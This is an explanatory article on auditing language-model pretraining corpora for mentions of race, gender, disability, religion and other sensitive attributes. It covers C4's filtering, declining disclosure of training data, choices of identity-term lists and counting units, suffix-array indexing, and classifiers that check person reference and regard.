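# Auditing the demographic and sensitive-attribute content of a partly known text corpus

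## What a training corpus contains and how much outsiders know of it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a large collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code that developers train it on before teaching it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Much of that text is about people, and some passages refer to a person or group by a sensitive attribute (race, gender, disability, religion, nationality or sexual orientation). An audit of the corpus tries to find these passages, count them and determine how they present those people.

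A modern corpus is hard to audit because it runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of words, far more than anyone can read. Developers also often withhold some of the text, the names of its sources, the proportions in which they mixed those sources, or the rules they used to filter it. A corpus is partly known if its developers have withheld any of this or if nobody has examined some of the text.

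*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues), a Google Research scheme for planning such audits, lists four purposes for them: building a new dataset, deciding what an existing one is fit for, looking for the causes of a model's behavior, and auditing in the narrow sense, to fill gaps in documentation, satisfy a legal duty or inform the public. Privacy watchdogs cannot assess whether developers trained on sensitive data, according to *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press that still regards the new disclosure rules as the best available chance of learning something about what the training data contains. Researchers also have reason to want audits, because many of them have measured bias in finished models and assumed that it came from the pretraining text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues,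 2021) points out that this assumption was not easy to verify.

### From the web to the training run

Dodge and colleagues examined C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which is a convenient example because anyone can download it. Its text comes from Common Crawl, a project that crawls the web and publishes monthly snapshots, each typically holding terabytes of text. C4's makers took the April 2019 snapshot and tried to reduce it to natural English.

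A language-detection program estimated the probability that each page was in English, and the makers kept pages that scored at least 0.99. They cut lines that did not end in a punctuation mark or had fewer than three words, which removed menus and buttons. They discarded documents with fewer than five sentences or with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. Finally, they removed any document containing a word from a blocklist originally created to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocompletions.

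The English part of the snapshot held 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens. All the filters except the blocklist reduced that to 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, removing about six sevenths of the tokens. Adding the blocklist left 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. It removed 8 percent of the remaining documents but 21 percent of the remaining tokens, because the documents it caught were on average more than three times as long as those it kept.

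As the example shows, the answer depends on the unit. In C4, a document is the text scraped from a single web address. (The introduction to the C4 study mistakenly lists 365 million "domains"; a domain such as nytimes.com supplies many documents.) A token is the unit into which software called a tokenizer splits text, roughly a word or punctuation mark, and tokenizers differ in how they split it. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, recounted C4 with another tokenizer and got 153.6 billion tokens, which is within 2 percent of the original count. But the tokenizers that models use often cut words into smaller pieces, so token counts from two developers may not be comparable.

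Most pipelines also include deduplication, the removal of repeated text. Elazar and colleagues looked for exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each document and finding matches. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. So were more than 60 percent of those in The Pile, whose makers had repeated some sources on purpose. An auditor has to decide whether a slur that occurs in a thousand copies of one page counts once or a thousand times. An audit of what the model was trained on should count every copy.

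C4 comes from a single crawl, but many developers combine several sources in chosen proportions, called the mixture. Dodge and colleagues report that the mixture for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was 60 percent filtered Common Crawl, 22 percent a second web collection, 8 percent each from two book collections and 3 percent Wikipedia (figures rounded). The Common Crawl portion came from 41 monthly snapshots, and filtering and deduplication shrank it from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

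### Four questions about the people in a corpus

Auditors tend to conflate four questions: whom the writers mention, what they say about those people, who the writers are, and which variety of the language they use. The answers can differ greatly, as they do in C4.

A mention is a passage that refers to a person or group as having a sensitive attribute, whoever wrote it. To find mentions, Dodge and colleagues ran 22 search patterns for words connected with gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion. This search measures frequency but not tone, so they also counted the positive and negative words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab". Of the 3.4 million such words near "Jewish", 73.2 percent were positive, compared with 65.7 percent of the 1.2 million near "Arab". The gap narrowed to 4.5 points in New York Times articles and vanished in articles from Al Jazeera. These counts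 give only a rough measure of tone, because a positive word in a paragraph about an Arab restaurant may describe the food.

It is much harder to determine who wrote the text. Web pages rarely record their writers' race or religion, and Dodge and colleagues considered it "both infeasible and ethically questionable" to work these out. They instead used the country where each page is hosted. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3 percent were in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each had 0.1 percent as many or fewer, despite having tens of millions of English speakers each. Some of that imbalance is surely real, but some must be an artifact of the method, because a Nigerian writer whose site is hosted in the United States counts as American.

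A statistical model built from 60 million geolocated tweets classified 97.8 percent of C4's documents as White-aligned English and 0.07 percent, or about 255,000 documents, as African American English. The second figure is not an estimate of the share written by Black authors, since a Black journalist or lawyer may publish nothing in the dialect. Dodge and colleagues decline to infer authorship, but their discussion still refers to documents "associated with Black and Hispanic authors", based on the dialect measurement.

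Díaz and colleagues divide the subject differently, into who is in the data, what content is in it, and how the two occur together. They put dialect under "who", with identity terms, and the origin of the text under "what". This division works well for planning, and stereotypes show up under the third heading. For interpreting a result, it is safer to separate dialect and authorship from mentions, because a corpus can contain a lot of text about a group but hardly any by its members.

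The distinction also affects which kind of harm a finding suggests. Representational harm occurs when a text or system depicts a group unfavorably, as in the difference between "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4. Allocational harm occurs when a group receives less of some good. Dodge and colleagues classify the exclusion of minority text as allocational, arguing that a model trained on little text from or about a group will perform poorly for its members, who then benefit less from translation or search. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, count every form of underrepresentation as allocational. This seems too broad, because whether missing text harms anyone depends on what a model later does. Both harms are still worth tracking together, if only because a filter that removes hostile passages about a group can also reduce how much text mentions that group.

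### What outsiders can see

How many of these questions an auditor can answer depends on what the developer has released. There are four situations.

In the best cases, the full text is open. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, trained its Olmo 3 models on Dolma 3, a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens that it released in full (Ai2, 2025). The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to the files. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of November 30, 2026, announced five small models together with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. A researcher can count something in that training text and then check whether the model changed as it trained on more of it. On a smaller scale, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) offers 294,369 Polish documents from before 1918, with a ledger that gives the identifier, source and size of each, so every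 passage can be traced to its source.

A corpus's text can be open while its origin stays unclear. Of the ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues compared, only five recorded the web addresses of their documents. The Pile was among the other five. It was used to train Pythia, the 2023 family of research models on which Ai2 patterned Olmicro. Anyone with a copy of The Pile can search all of its text, and may know that a passage belongs to the books portion without knowing which site or person it came from. Even a web address doesn't always show how a text was produced. The website that contributes the most tokens to C4 is patents.google.com, and more than a tenth of the patents there come from offices that require filing in a language other than English, so much of the English text of those patents may be machine-translated.

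Some developers publish the recipe for a corpus but withhold the text. GPT-3 is the classic case, since its percentages were published but its corpus is unavailable. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, gives a more recent recipe. It puts the size of the corpus at 804,755,808,835 tokens and divides training into three phases of 68.9, 26.1 and 5.0 percent. The first phase consists of "broad filtered web text, books, scientific articles and code", with no split among the four. From the recipe alone, an auditor could not tell whether web pages make up a tenth of that phase or nine tenths, let alone how often they mention disabled people. The report also supplies cryptographic fingerprints, which an auditor could use to confirm that a copy is genuine but not to learn what it contains.

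Finally, a developer may publish neither. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) says in one sentence that the training data of GPT-5.2 included information publicly available on the internet, information from third-party partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. This description gives an auditor little to examine. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is also short, beginning on page 6 and ending by page 7.

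A developer can release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without releasing the text used to train it. When Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model in December, it stressed that customers could run the model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Customers can do both without seeing the text on which Amazon trained the model.

### Whether disclosure is improving

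Filters determine which mentions of demographic and sensitive attributes remain in a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models, most of them found through six public leaderboards, and grouped the methods for filtering out harmful text into eight kinds.

| Kind of filter | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative source | Developers use only collections that researchers already trust | BERT, from Wikipedia and a book corpus |
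| Document seeding | A rule of thumb picks pages from the web | OpenWebText, from links with at least three upvotes on Reddit |
| Quality-based | A classifier drops pages too unlike a trusted sample | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | A classifier flags harmful text for removal | Dolma |
| Rule-based | A word list or other fixed rule triggers removal | C4 |
| URL blacklist | Developers exclude listed websites | RefinedWeb |
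| Human in the loop | People choose sources or label text | BLOOM, with a list of approved sites from community hackathons |
| Safety policy | The team applies a policy of its own | Gemini |

They found no mention of any such filter for ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. The absence is less informative for some of these, such as Alpaca and Zephyr, which are adaptations of other developers' models and had no pretraining corpus of their own to filter.

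Stranisci and Hardmeier divide this material into three periods. In the first, developers released models such as BERT without considering harmful content. In the second, developers filtered their data and published their methods and results. Developers now tend to release neither scripts nor results and to describe the filtering in a general sentence or two, as Google did for its Gemma models when it referred to "heuristics and model-based classifiers". The boundaries between periods are not exact, since Stranisci and Hardmeier credit a 2021 critique of large language models with starting the second period, but their example of it, C4, dates from 2020. The trend toward vaguer reports is easier to accept because other counts also show it.

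Stanford researchers score AI companies each year on how open they are about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 within a year, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. The drop probably overstates the decline in openness. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers made several indicators stricter for that edition and scored some companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time.

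Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoid this problem by applying the same 24 of the index's indicators, all about pretraining, to 41 model releases and comparing each release with the one before it in the same family. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek went from 6 points to 3 over six releases. Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, but the rise came from fuller accounts of processing and hardware. The first Llama report named its sources and their proportions, and no later one in the comparison did so in as much detail. A low score means that the documents fell short of a fairly demanding criterion, and the second author checked the first author's coding instead of scoring independently, so one-point differences should be read cautiously.

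The study's figures on composition are the most useful for a demographic audit. Of the 41 releases, 37 adequately documented how much text the corpus held, three documented its subject areas, and two documented its languages. All 14 releases in the open-source group gave outsiders enough to replicate the data, but none met the criterion on languages. When the text is available, auditors will therefore usually have to measure its composition themselves.

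## Choosing the groups, the unit of counting and the word list

An auditor who has the text still has to make four decisions before counting, any of which can reverse a finding: which groups to look for, what to count as one hit, what to compare the counts with, and which words to search for.

### Sorting people into categories

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses nine categories that follow anti-discrimination law. Many jurisdictions protect seven of them: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, and religion. Only some places protect the other two, socioeconomic status and physical appearance, for example under French labor law or Berlin's state law. The paper uses the categories to test how well language models detect biased text, but an auditor can also use them for neutral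 mentions because they classify groups rather than harms.

Majumdar and colleagues faced hard cases because they combined twelve existing datasets whose makers had labeled the same people differently. One dataset put bias against Arabs under race and another put it under religion. Majumdar and colleagues chose race, reasoning that hostility to Arabs goes beyond hostility to Islam, and kept religion for explicitly religious identities such as Muslims. They put "Jewish" under both race and religion, "transgender" under gender rather than sexual orientation, and pregnancy under gender rather than physical appearance. They put "Chinese" and "Mexican" under nationality, but "Asian" and "Hispanic" under race. They applied these rules to the existing labels without rereading the texts, so a passage about Chinese Americans could be counted under nationality even if its subject was ethnicity.

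Other researchers define the groups differently. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, searched part of Common Crawl for 97 keywords in ten classes. They put "arab" under race, as Majumdar and colleagues do, but "jewish" only under religion. Their classes include dietary habits, fertility and place of residence, but not age.

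Suppose a search finds 300 mentions of Black people, 100 of Arabs, 500 of Christians, 200 of Muslims and 150 of Jews.

| Rule | Race | Religion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabs and Jews under religion only | 300 | 950 | 1,250 |
| Arabs under race, Jews under religion (Udagawa and colleagues) | 400 | 850 | 1,250 |
| Arabs under race, Jews under both (Majumdar and colleagues) | 550 | 850 | 1,400 |

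The race total nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the search found the same passages each time. The last row also adds up to more than the 1,250 mentions found, because every mention of Jews counts twice. Double counting is acceptable here, but an auditor who turns such totals into percentages should warn readers that they will add up to more than 100.

Merged categories are also a problem, because their totals can't be split into separate figures. Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, present TIDAL, a very long list of identity terms in only three groups. One group combines race, nationality and ethnicity, which they consider inconsistent and sometimes redundant across cultures. Another combines sexual orientation with gender identity, gender expression and sex characteristics, so its total can't give a figure for sexual orientation alone. The third is religion. Adding up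 separate categories to match a merged one is also inexact, because texts that belong to more than one are counted more than once. About 12 percent of the biased texts that Majumdar and colleagues assembled target more than one category, most often gender together with either sexual orientation or race.

The simplest remedy is to record a separate count for every term and group the terms only at the end. Readers who would put "Arab" in a different group can then recalculate the totals.

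### The unit and the denominator

Prevalence is a share, so measuring it requires a unit to count and a total to divide by. For example, a tiny corpus might contain one long article and four short notices. The article has 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences and uses "deaf" 12 times across 10 of those sentences. Each notice has 100 tokens in 5 sentences and uses "blind" once.

| Unit | "deaf" | "blind" |
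|---|---|---|
| Documents (of 5) | 1, or 20% | 4, or 80% |
| Sentences (of 70) | 10, or 14.3% | 4, or 5.7% |
| Tokens (of 1,400) | 12, or 0.86% | 4, or 0.29% |

Blind people are mentioned in four times as many documents as deaf people, but mentions of deaf people make up three times as many tokens.

In real corpora too, rankings can depend on the unit of counting. Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for a lexicon of offensive terms. At least one such term appeared in 17 percent of documents in peS2o, which consists of academic papers, and in 9 percent of documents in OSCAR, which consists of web pages. But OSCAR had nearly four times as many offensive terms per token. The median document has 4,582 tokens in peS2o and 423 in OSCAR, so a typical paper has about eleven times as many chances to contain an offensive term. The top website in C4 also changes with the unit, from patents.google.com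 by tokens to nytimes.com by documents.

The right unit depends on what the auditor wants to know. Models are trained on tokens, so occurrences per token come closest to measuring a model's exposure to a word. Filters usually drop whole documents, so documents are the natural unit for studying filters. Sentences suit questions about how writers describe a group, but some descriptions run across more than one sentence. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that their software, which works sentence by sentence, can miss a stereotype when one sentence names the group and the next refers to it as "they". Udagawa and colleagues kept only sentences of more than 16 and fewer than 128 tokens, which excludes short statements such as "My brother is deaf." They also used at most 100,000 sentences per keyword, so their data are suited to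 studying how writers describe each group but not how often writers mention it.

The denominator needs as much care. In C4, the paragraphs Dodge and colleagues found for "Jewish" hold 249.8 million words, and those for "Arab" hold 134.8 million. An audit can report these counts as a 65 to 35 split between the two, or as roughly 0.16 and 0.09 percent of the corpus. The split makes the gap prominent but hides how small both amounts are, and the percentages do the reverse. An audit should give both, along with the raw counts.

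Raw counts are misleading when corpora differ in size. Elazar and colleagues found 2.85 billion inoffensive mentions of minority groups in mC4-en, a very large web corpus, and 146 million in C4, but the rates per thousand tokens are similar, at 1.05 and 0.95. The highest rate, 6.1 per thousand, was in a collection of image captions. Some of those mentions may be spurious, because "Black" is one of the most common words in the captions and often describes an object.

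### Too little compared with what?

A statement that a corpus underrepresents a group assumes some proper share. Görge and colleagues assume equal shares. They count the matches for each group, convert the counts to proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute a Demographic Representation Score for the M groups in a category:

DR = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − 1/M|

The score is the fraction of matches that would have to move from one group to another to make all groups equal. If five religions have 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 percent of the matches, the differences from 20 percent are 40, 0, 10, 14 and 16 points, and half their sum gives a score of 0.40. (The paper gives the maximum as 1/M, which is correct only for two groups. If one religion of five had every match, the score would be 0.8.)

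Equal shares require no outside data, and the target does not carry over existing inequalities in population or publishing. They also fit the aim of giving a model a similar amount of material on every group. However, the target depends on how the auditor divides people up. With five religions, Christianity's target is 20 percent. If the auditor lists Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians separately, there are seven groups, and Christianity's combined target rises to 43 percent. Görge and colleagues say they chose the five religions with the most members, but their list includes Judaism and omits Sikhism, which has more members.

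Using equal shares also raises the question of whether to adjust for the length of each group's word list. HELM, a set of tests for language models from which Görge and colleagues adapted the score, divides each group's count by the number of words on its list. Suppose 20 Christian terms yield 8,000 matches and five Buddhist terms yield 3,000. The Christian total is higher, but after the division the Buddhist figure is higher, at 600 matches per term against 400. Görge and colleagues reject the division for corpora because English has more Christian vocabulary than Buddhist vocabulary, and dividing would conceal that. They are right, but raw counts are fair only if each list is close to complete. To check this, they sensibly suggest adding words until the score stops changing.

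As a second possible yardstick, an auditor can replace 1/M in the formula with each group's share of some population, so that the score measures how far the text departs from the people it supposedly describes. Unlike equal shares, this does not expect a group of ten million to fill as much text as a group of a billion. The two yardsticks can give very different results. A religion with 10 percent of the matches has half its expected share if five religions are given equal shares, but ten times its expected share if it has 1 percent of the population. The auditor still has to choose a population, since the residents of the United States, the world's English speakers and the world as a whole would each give a different target. Censuses also count some attributes, such as religion, much more consistently than others, such as sexual orientation.

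A third option is to set no target, as Dodge and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues do for their counts of identity terms. People write about groups for many reasons, including wars, elections and lawsuits, and no principle determines how much of a corpus each group should fill. But readers can't tell from a count alone whether anything is wrong. I would still make this the default for a general audit and add a target only when the audit's purpose supplies one. For a developer who worries that a model will know too little about a group, for instance, the absolute amount of text matters more than the share. The "Arab" paragraphs in C4 make up less than a thousandth of the corpus but contain more than a hundred million words.

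### Four word lists

Most audits find mentions by searching for identity terms. Researchers' lists of these terms differ in length by a factor of several hundred. Two of the longer ones are TIDAL and HolisticBias. Researchers at Meta built HolisticBias for testing models, and Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) describes it.

| List | Size | Coverage | Where the terms came from |
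|---|---|---|---|
| C4 patterns (Dodge and colleagues) | 22 patterns | Gender, sexual orientation, race, religion | The researchers' own selection |
| Keywords of Udagawa and colleagues | 97 | Ten classes | Company diversity policies, suggestions from a language model, selection by hand |
| HolisticBias (Meta AI) | Over 500 | About a dozen categories | Sample terms, automatic expansion, advice from experts and members of the groups |
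| TIDAL (Klu and Sethi) | About 15,100 | Three groups | United Nations tables, a political-science coding scheme, advocacy groups' glossaries, Wikipedia |

The C4 list consists of search patterns that can match several forms of a word at once. For example, latin[oax]s? matches "Latino", "Latina", "Latinx" and their plurals. Six of the 22 patterns concern sexual orientation, but none covers disability, nationality, Hindus or Native Americans. The C4 study therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the corpus mentions disabled people.

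Udagawa and colleagues use 97 keywords, of which 63 are nationalities and six cover disability (autistic, blind, deaf, depression, disabled and wheelchair). Their class for gender and sexuality includes "queer" and "trans" but not "gay" or "lesbian", so an auditor who used its total to measure text about sexual minorities would miss most of that text.

HolisticBias is finer-grained, with terms such as "Japanese" where earlier lists had only "Asian". Klu and Sethi count 594 terms in it. Meta AI says the list uses terms that people apply to themselves, which suits testing a model with polite language. A corpus also contains words that hostile writers use, so an auditor looking for hostile text would have to add those.

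Published counts of the terms in TIDAL differ. The paper's abstract gives 15,123, and the abstract on Klu and Sethi's page at Google Research gives 15,135. The body of the paper lists 1,419 main entries and more than 13,709 related forms, which makes at least 15,128, and the figures in its comparison with other lists add up to 15,713. The breakdown by group supports 15,123, so that is the figure to cite, but anyone using the list should count the entries in the file.

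The list is also narrower than its size suggests. About two thirds of the entries combine an identity term with a word for people, such as "trans folks". Race, nationality or ethnicity accounts for 13,762 entries, gender or sexuality for 1,046, and religion for 355. The list omits disability and age, so the list of 97 keywords is more useful for disability.

Klu and Sethi tested whether including variant forms in the word list helps. They ran several matching methods on online comments in which human readers had marked the identities mentioned. One method reduced each word to its dictionary form and looked for main entries only, while another looked for every variant on the list. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were practically the same, at 91.13 percent for the first and 91.11 percent for the second. The variants did help with religion, where they cut the number of missed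 labels from 1,298 to 804.

The matching method made a much bigger difference. When Klu and Sethi counted terms even when they appeared inside longer words, they got 24,665 false positives for race, nationality and ethnicity. Matching only whole words reduced that to 4,523 but added 17 misses. Many of the remaining errors come from words with several senses, such as "black", which a word list alone cannot resolve.

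Developers have run such searches on their own data. Udagawa and colleagues cite Google's report on PaLM, a 2022 language model, as an example of detecting groups by keyword. In 2023, Meta counted HolisticBias terms in the pretraining data for Llama 2 and published the most frequent ones in five categories, which did not include disability. It left "white", "black" and "straight" out of the rankings because those words often mean something else. This avoided many false positives, but it also removed the usual names of two large racial groups from the ranking for race. Outsiders cannot add the missing counts because Meta did not release the corpus.

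### What the lists miss

Every word list goes out of date as new terms appear. The C4 pattern that matches "Latinx", for example, does not match the newer "Latine". Reclaimed words are harder to handle, because a term can be an insult from one writer and a self-description from another. TIDAL has 124 entries that can be either neutral or pejorative. It records both possibilities, but the auditor has to work out which one applies.

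Klu and Sethi asked linguists to add common misspellings to their word list, whereas Görge and colleagues require correct spelling. Görge and colleagues also exclude compounds, to avoid counting "male developer" once as a phrase and again for "male". These rules keep the statistics clean because each match is a single, unambiguous label. Including misspellings is better for finding text, particularly on forums where people write carelessly or disguise slurs to get past moderators. An auditor can get both benefits by searching with the longer list and merging overlapping matches before counting.

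Görge and colleagues also describe a way to generate lists for any category. A language model proposes terms for each group in several runs, software removes those that never occur in the corpus, and people check the rest. One of their two options for choosing which terms to check is to take the most frequent. This saves labor but tends to leave out small groups and unusual names, which auditors are often trying to find.

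Phrases are easy to miss because their wording varies. A search for "disabled people" misses "people with disabilities" and "people who have a disability". Other phrases imply a group without naming it, such as "same-sex marriage", which Klu and Sethi say TIDAL does not yet cover. A word list in another language may also need more forms of each word. The English adjective "deaf", for example, has four forms in Spanish (sordo, sorda, sordos, sordas). TIDAL's format allows for other languages, but the published analysis covers only English.

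The most serious gap concerns majorities. Writers seldom mention that a judge can hear, though they do mention that a judge is deaf, and they seldom describe people as white, straight or cisgender in places where most people are. Udagawa and colleagues have keywords for "blind" and "deaf" but none for sighted or hearing people, and even a list that had them would find few matches. A count of "white" therefore covers only passages in which someone thought whiteness worth mentioning, which are a small and unrepresentative part of all the text about white people. This makes both equal shares and population shares less reliable as benchmarks wherever one group is the default. A corpus in which "Black" and "white" occur equally often may still have unequal amounts of text about Black and white people.

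To estimate what a word list misses, an auditor has to read a sample of the text that the search did not match.

### Counting in terabytes of text

With a fixed list of terms, the most direct method is to read the whole corpus once and count each term. Elazar and colleagues split each corpus into pieces, counted them in parallel, and added up the results. They analyzed more than 35 terabytes on a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory. Counts made this way are exact as long as the table of things to count fits in memory, and a table of 15,000 identity terms easily does. The table would be too large for open-ended questions, such as which ten-word sequences are most common, so for those Elazar and colleagues stored only a fingerprint of each sequence. Those counts are approximate because two sequences occasionally get the same fingerprint.

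When auditors keep adding missing terms to the word list, building an index is more convenient than making a single pass through the corpus. Elazar and colleagues used an inverted index, which stores the documents that contain each word, much as the index at the back of a book lists the pages. To find documents that contain both "deaf" and "school", the software looks up each word and keeps the documents listed under both.

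A suffix array can count any string, including long phrases. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. For the text "deaf people and blind people", the suffixes that start at a word are, in alphabetical order:

1. and blind people
2. blind people
3. deaf people and blind people
4. people
5. people and blind people

All suffixes that begin with "people" are now next to each other, at positions 4 and 5, so the word occurs twice. The array stores only the starting points of the suffixes, in this order. To count a phrase, the software finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it by repeatedly halving the search range. Even with a trillion starting points, each search takes about 40 steps.

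The drawback of a suffix array is its size. Vu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, put the space needed to build one at four to eight bytes per character of text, so a one-terabyte corpus would need several terabytes. They used a compressed version, the FM-index, which rearranges the text to list the character just before each suffix, with the suffixes in sorted order. This tends to put similar characters side by side, which makes the result easy to compress, and the software can search it by working backward from the last character of the query. Their index of Wikipedia took 13 gigabytes for 14 gigabytes of text, and their index of Reddit posts was slightly larger than the posts themselves, but an ordinary suffix array would have been far larger.

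Infini-gram, a later tool, uses suffix arrays on tokenized text. Its successor, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), builds an FM-index on the raw bytes, 18 times as fast as the best earlier FM-index software and with less than a third of the memory. It can search an index stored on disk, so an auditor does not need a machine with enormous memory.

An inverted index readily gives the number of documents that contain a term, while a suffix array or FM-index gives the number of occurrences. To count documents with either of those, the auditor has to locate every hit and check which document it is in. A search of raw bytes for "man" also matches "woman", and matches of this kind were most of Klu and Sethi's false positives. Putting a space on each side of the word prevents these matches but misses some real ones. Dodge and colleagues searched for "Jewish" and "Arab" this way, so they missed every instance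 followed directly by a comma or a period.

How the text was prepared also affects the counts. Vu and colleagues kept capital letters, so "Deaf", which many people use for a cultural community, and "deaf" need separate searches. They also removed near-duplicates before indexing, which shrank their Common Crawl portion of The Pile from 227 to 123 gigabytes and their Reddit posts from 420 to 345 gigabytes. Counts from such an index therefore miss the extra copies, and the shortfall is largest for groups mentioned mainly in text that websites copy from one another.

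## Deciding whether a match refers to a person and what it says of them

A search for "blind" finds blind people, but also blind dates, blind spots and blind faith. "Asian" finds Asian cuisine, and "Christian" finds people whose first name is Christian, whatever their religion. These false matches distort comparisons between groups because some terms have far more of them than others. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages with "blind" and 10,000 with "deaf", and that 4,000 of the first and 9,000 of the second refer to people. The raw counts are equal, but more than twice as many passages refer to deaf people as to blind people.

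An auditor has to find out whether each match refers to a person and, if it does, how the passage presents that person. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of matches, so auditors use language models or smaller classifiers, which also make errors.

### Checking that a match is a person

The auditor needs to work out what a matched word means in its passage, which linguists call word-sense disambiguation, and also what the word describes. "Blind" has the same meaning in "a blind man" and "a blind dog", and "Asian" means much the same in "an Asian woman" and "Asian cuisine", but only the first phrase in each pair refers to a person.

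Udagawa and colleagues use a large language model to check whether a keyword describes a person in the intended sense. They give each keyword a gloss, a short description that completes the phrase "a person (or people) ...". For "blind", the gloss might be "who cannot see". The model receives the passage, the keyword and the gloss, briefly explains how the passage uses the keyword, and answers yes, no or unsure. It should answer no if the keyword describes an animal, an object or an event, and unsure if the reference to a person is unclear, indirect or implicit.

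"Unsure" is a useful answer because many matches are borderline. "Gay bar" and "Muslim country" describe places, but they also convey something about people. If a model answers yes for 600 of 1,000 matches, no for 250 and unsure for 150, between 60 and 75 percent of the matches are mentions, depending on how the auditor treats the unsure ones. An audit should publish all three counts.

Running a large model on every match in a web corpus would take a lot of compute, so Udagawa and colleagues use one to label some of the matches, then train a small classifier on those labels to label the rest. Researchers call this distillation. The small classifier also learns the large model's mistakes, so the quality of the first labels limits the quality of the rest.

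Udagawa and colleagues report the quality of the labels as a kappa of about 0.59, with values from 0.56 to 0.70 in the checks that involved people. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each answer yes half the time, they will agree on half the passages by chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Values around 0.6 therefore mean the labels are informative but annotators still disagree about a sizable minority of passages. Some disagreements are mistakes, and others come from passages, like the one about the gay bar, that may have no right answer.

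Current models should be able to supply better labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on choosing a word's meaning from a list of dictionary senses. The leading models scored about 95 percent. For years, the best systems had scored between roughly 79 and 83 percent, though on an older version of the test with more errors in its answer key. The remaining difficulty is partly due to the dictionary. When three professional lexicographers independently reviewed the hardest items, their kappa was only 0.537. Merging closely related senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. This is encouraging for an audit, because "person or not" is a much coarser distinction than most of those in a dictionary. But the test covers English vocabulary in general, and a model can choose the right sense of "blind" yet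 fail to identify that the sentence is about a dog.

The same study supports distillation. Philippov and colleagues used leading models to relabel a standard training corpus, then retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. All three improved by several points on test data that had not been relabeled. A small model trained on the new labels can process a million items for about 13 cents. At that price, checking one word in each of C4's 365 million documents would cost less than 50 dollars.

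None of this recovers mentions that the keyword search missed, and Görge and colleagues criticize the pipeline for using only one keyword per group.

### Regard

After removing false matches, the auditor can assess how each passage presents the person. Sentiment analysis, the older approach, measures the emotional tone of the words. VADER, a common tool, looks up each word in a scored dictionary, applies rules to adjust for context, and gives the text a score from −1 to 1. Regard instead concerns the person's standing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) illustrates the difference with the sentence "The man worked as a pimp". Sentiment tools often rate it neutral because it has no emotional words, but its regard is negative because the occupation is stigmatized.

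Many researchers measure regard with a classifier that Sheng and colleagues trained on hand-labeled text from language models and released in 2019. The classifier is a poor fit for a broad corpus audit. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses it only for gender and race, on the grounds that its training covered nothing else. *Dialect vs Demographics* also lists sexual orientation among the attributes the classifier handles, but neither paper mentions disability or nationality.

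Udagawa and colleagues needed a method that covered all their classes, so they again started with a prompt. In it they name the keyword, repeat the gloss, and ask whether the regard for that person is predominantly positive, predominantly negative, or neither. Tying the question to the keyword matters when a sentence mentions several people. In "The deaf passenger thanked the rude driver", the regard for the deaf person is positive or neutral, although a sentiment tool might give the sentence a lower score because of "rude".

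Their regard classifier reached an F1 score of 0.91 averaged over passages (micro) and 0.82 averaged over the three labels (macro). When every passage gets exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, so the classifier was wrong about 9 percent of the time. The lower macro score means the classifier did worse on the less common labels. If the most common label had an F1 of 0.95, for example, the other two would average about 0.76. The most common label is probably neutral, which would make the classifier weakest on the positive and negative passages the auditor cares about. The scores may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Mixtral models, not people, checked the labels in the test set. The scores therefore measure agreement with larger models, and people might judge the same passages differently.

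A single scale from negative to positive also leaves out a lot. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) splits an author's attitude toward a person or group into several dimensions, and its title names advocacy, opposition, aid, harm and victimization. In the sentence "Landlords routinely turn away disabled tenants", the writer seems sympathetic to disabled people but presents them as victims, so annotators could reasonably label it positive, negative or neutral. If a corpus mentions disabled people mainly in sentences like this one, the share of each label will not reveal it.

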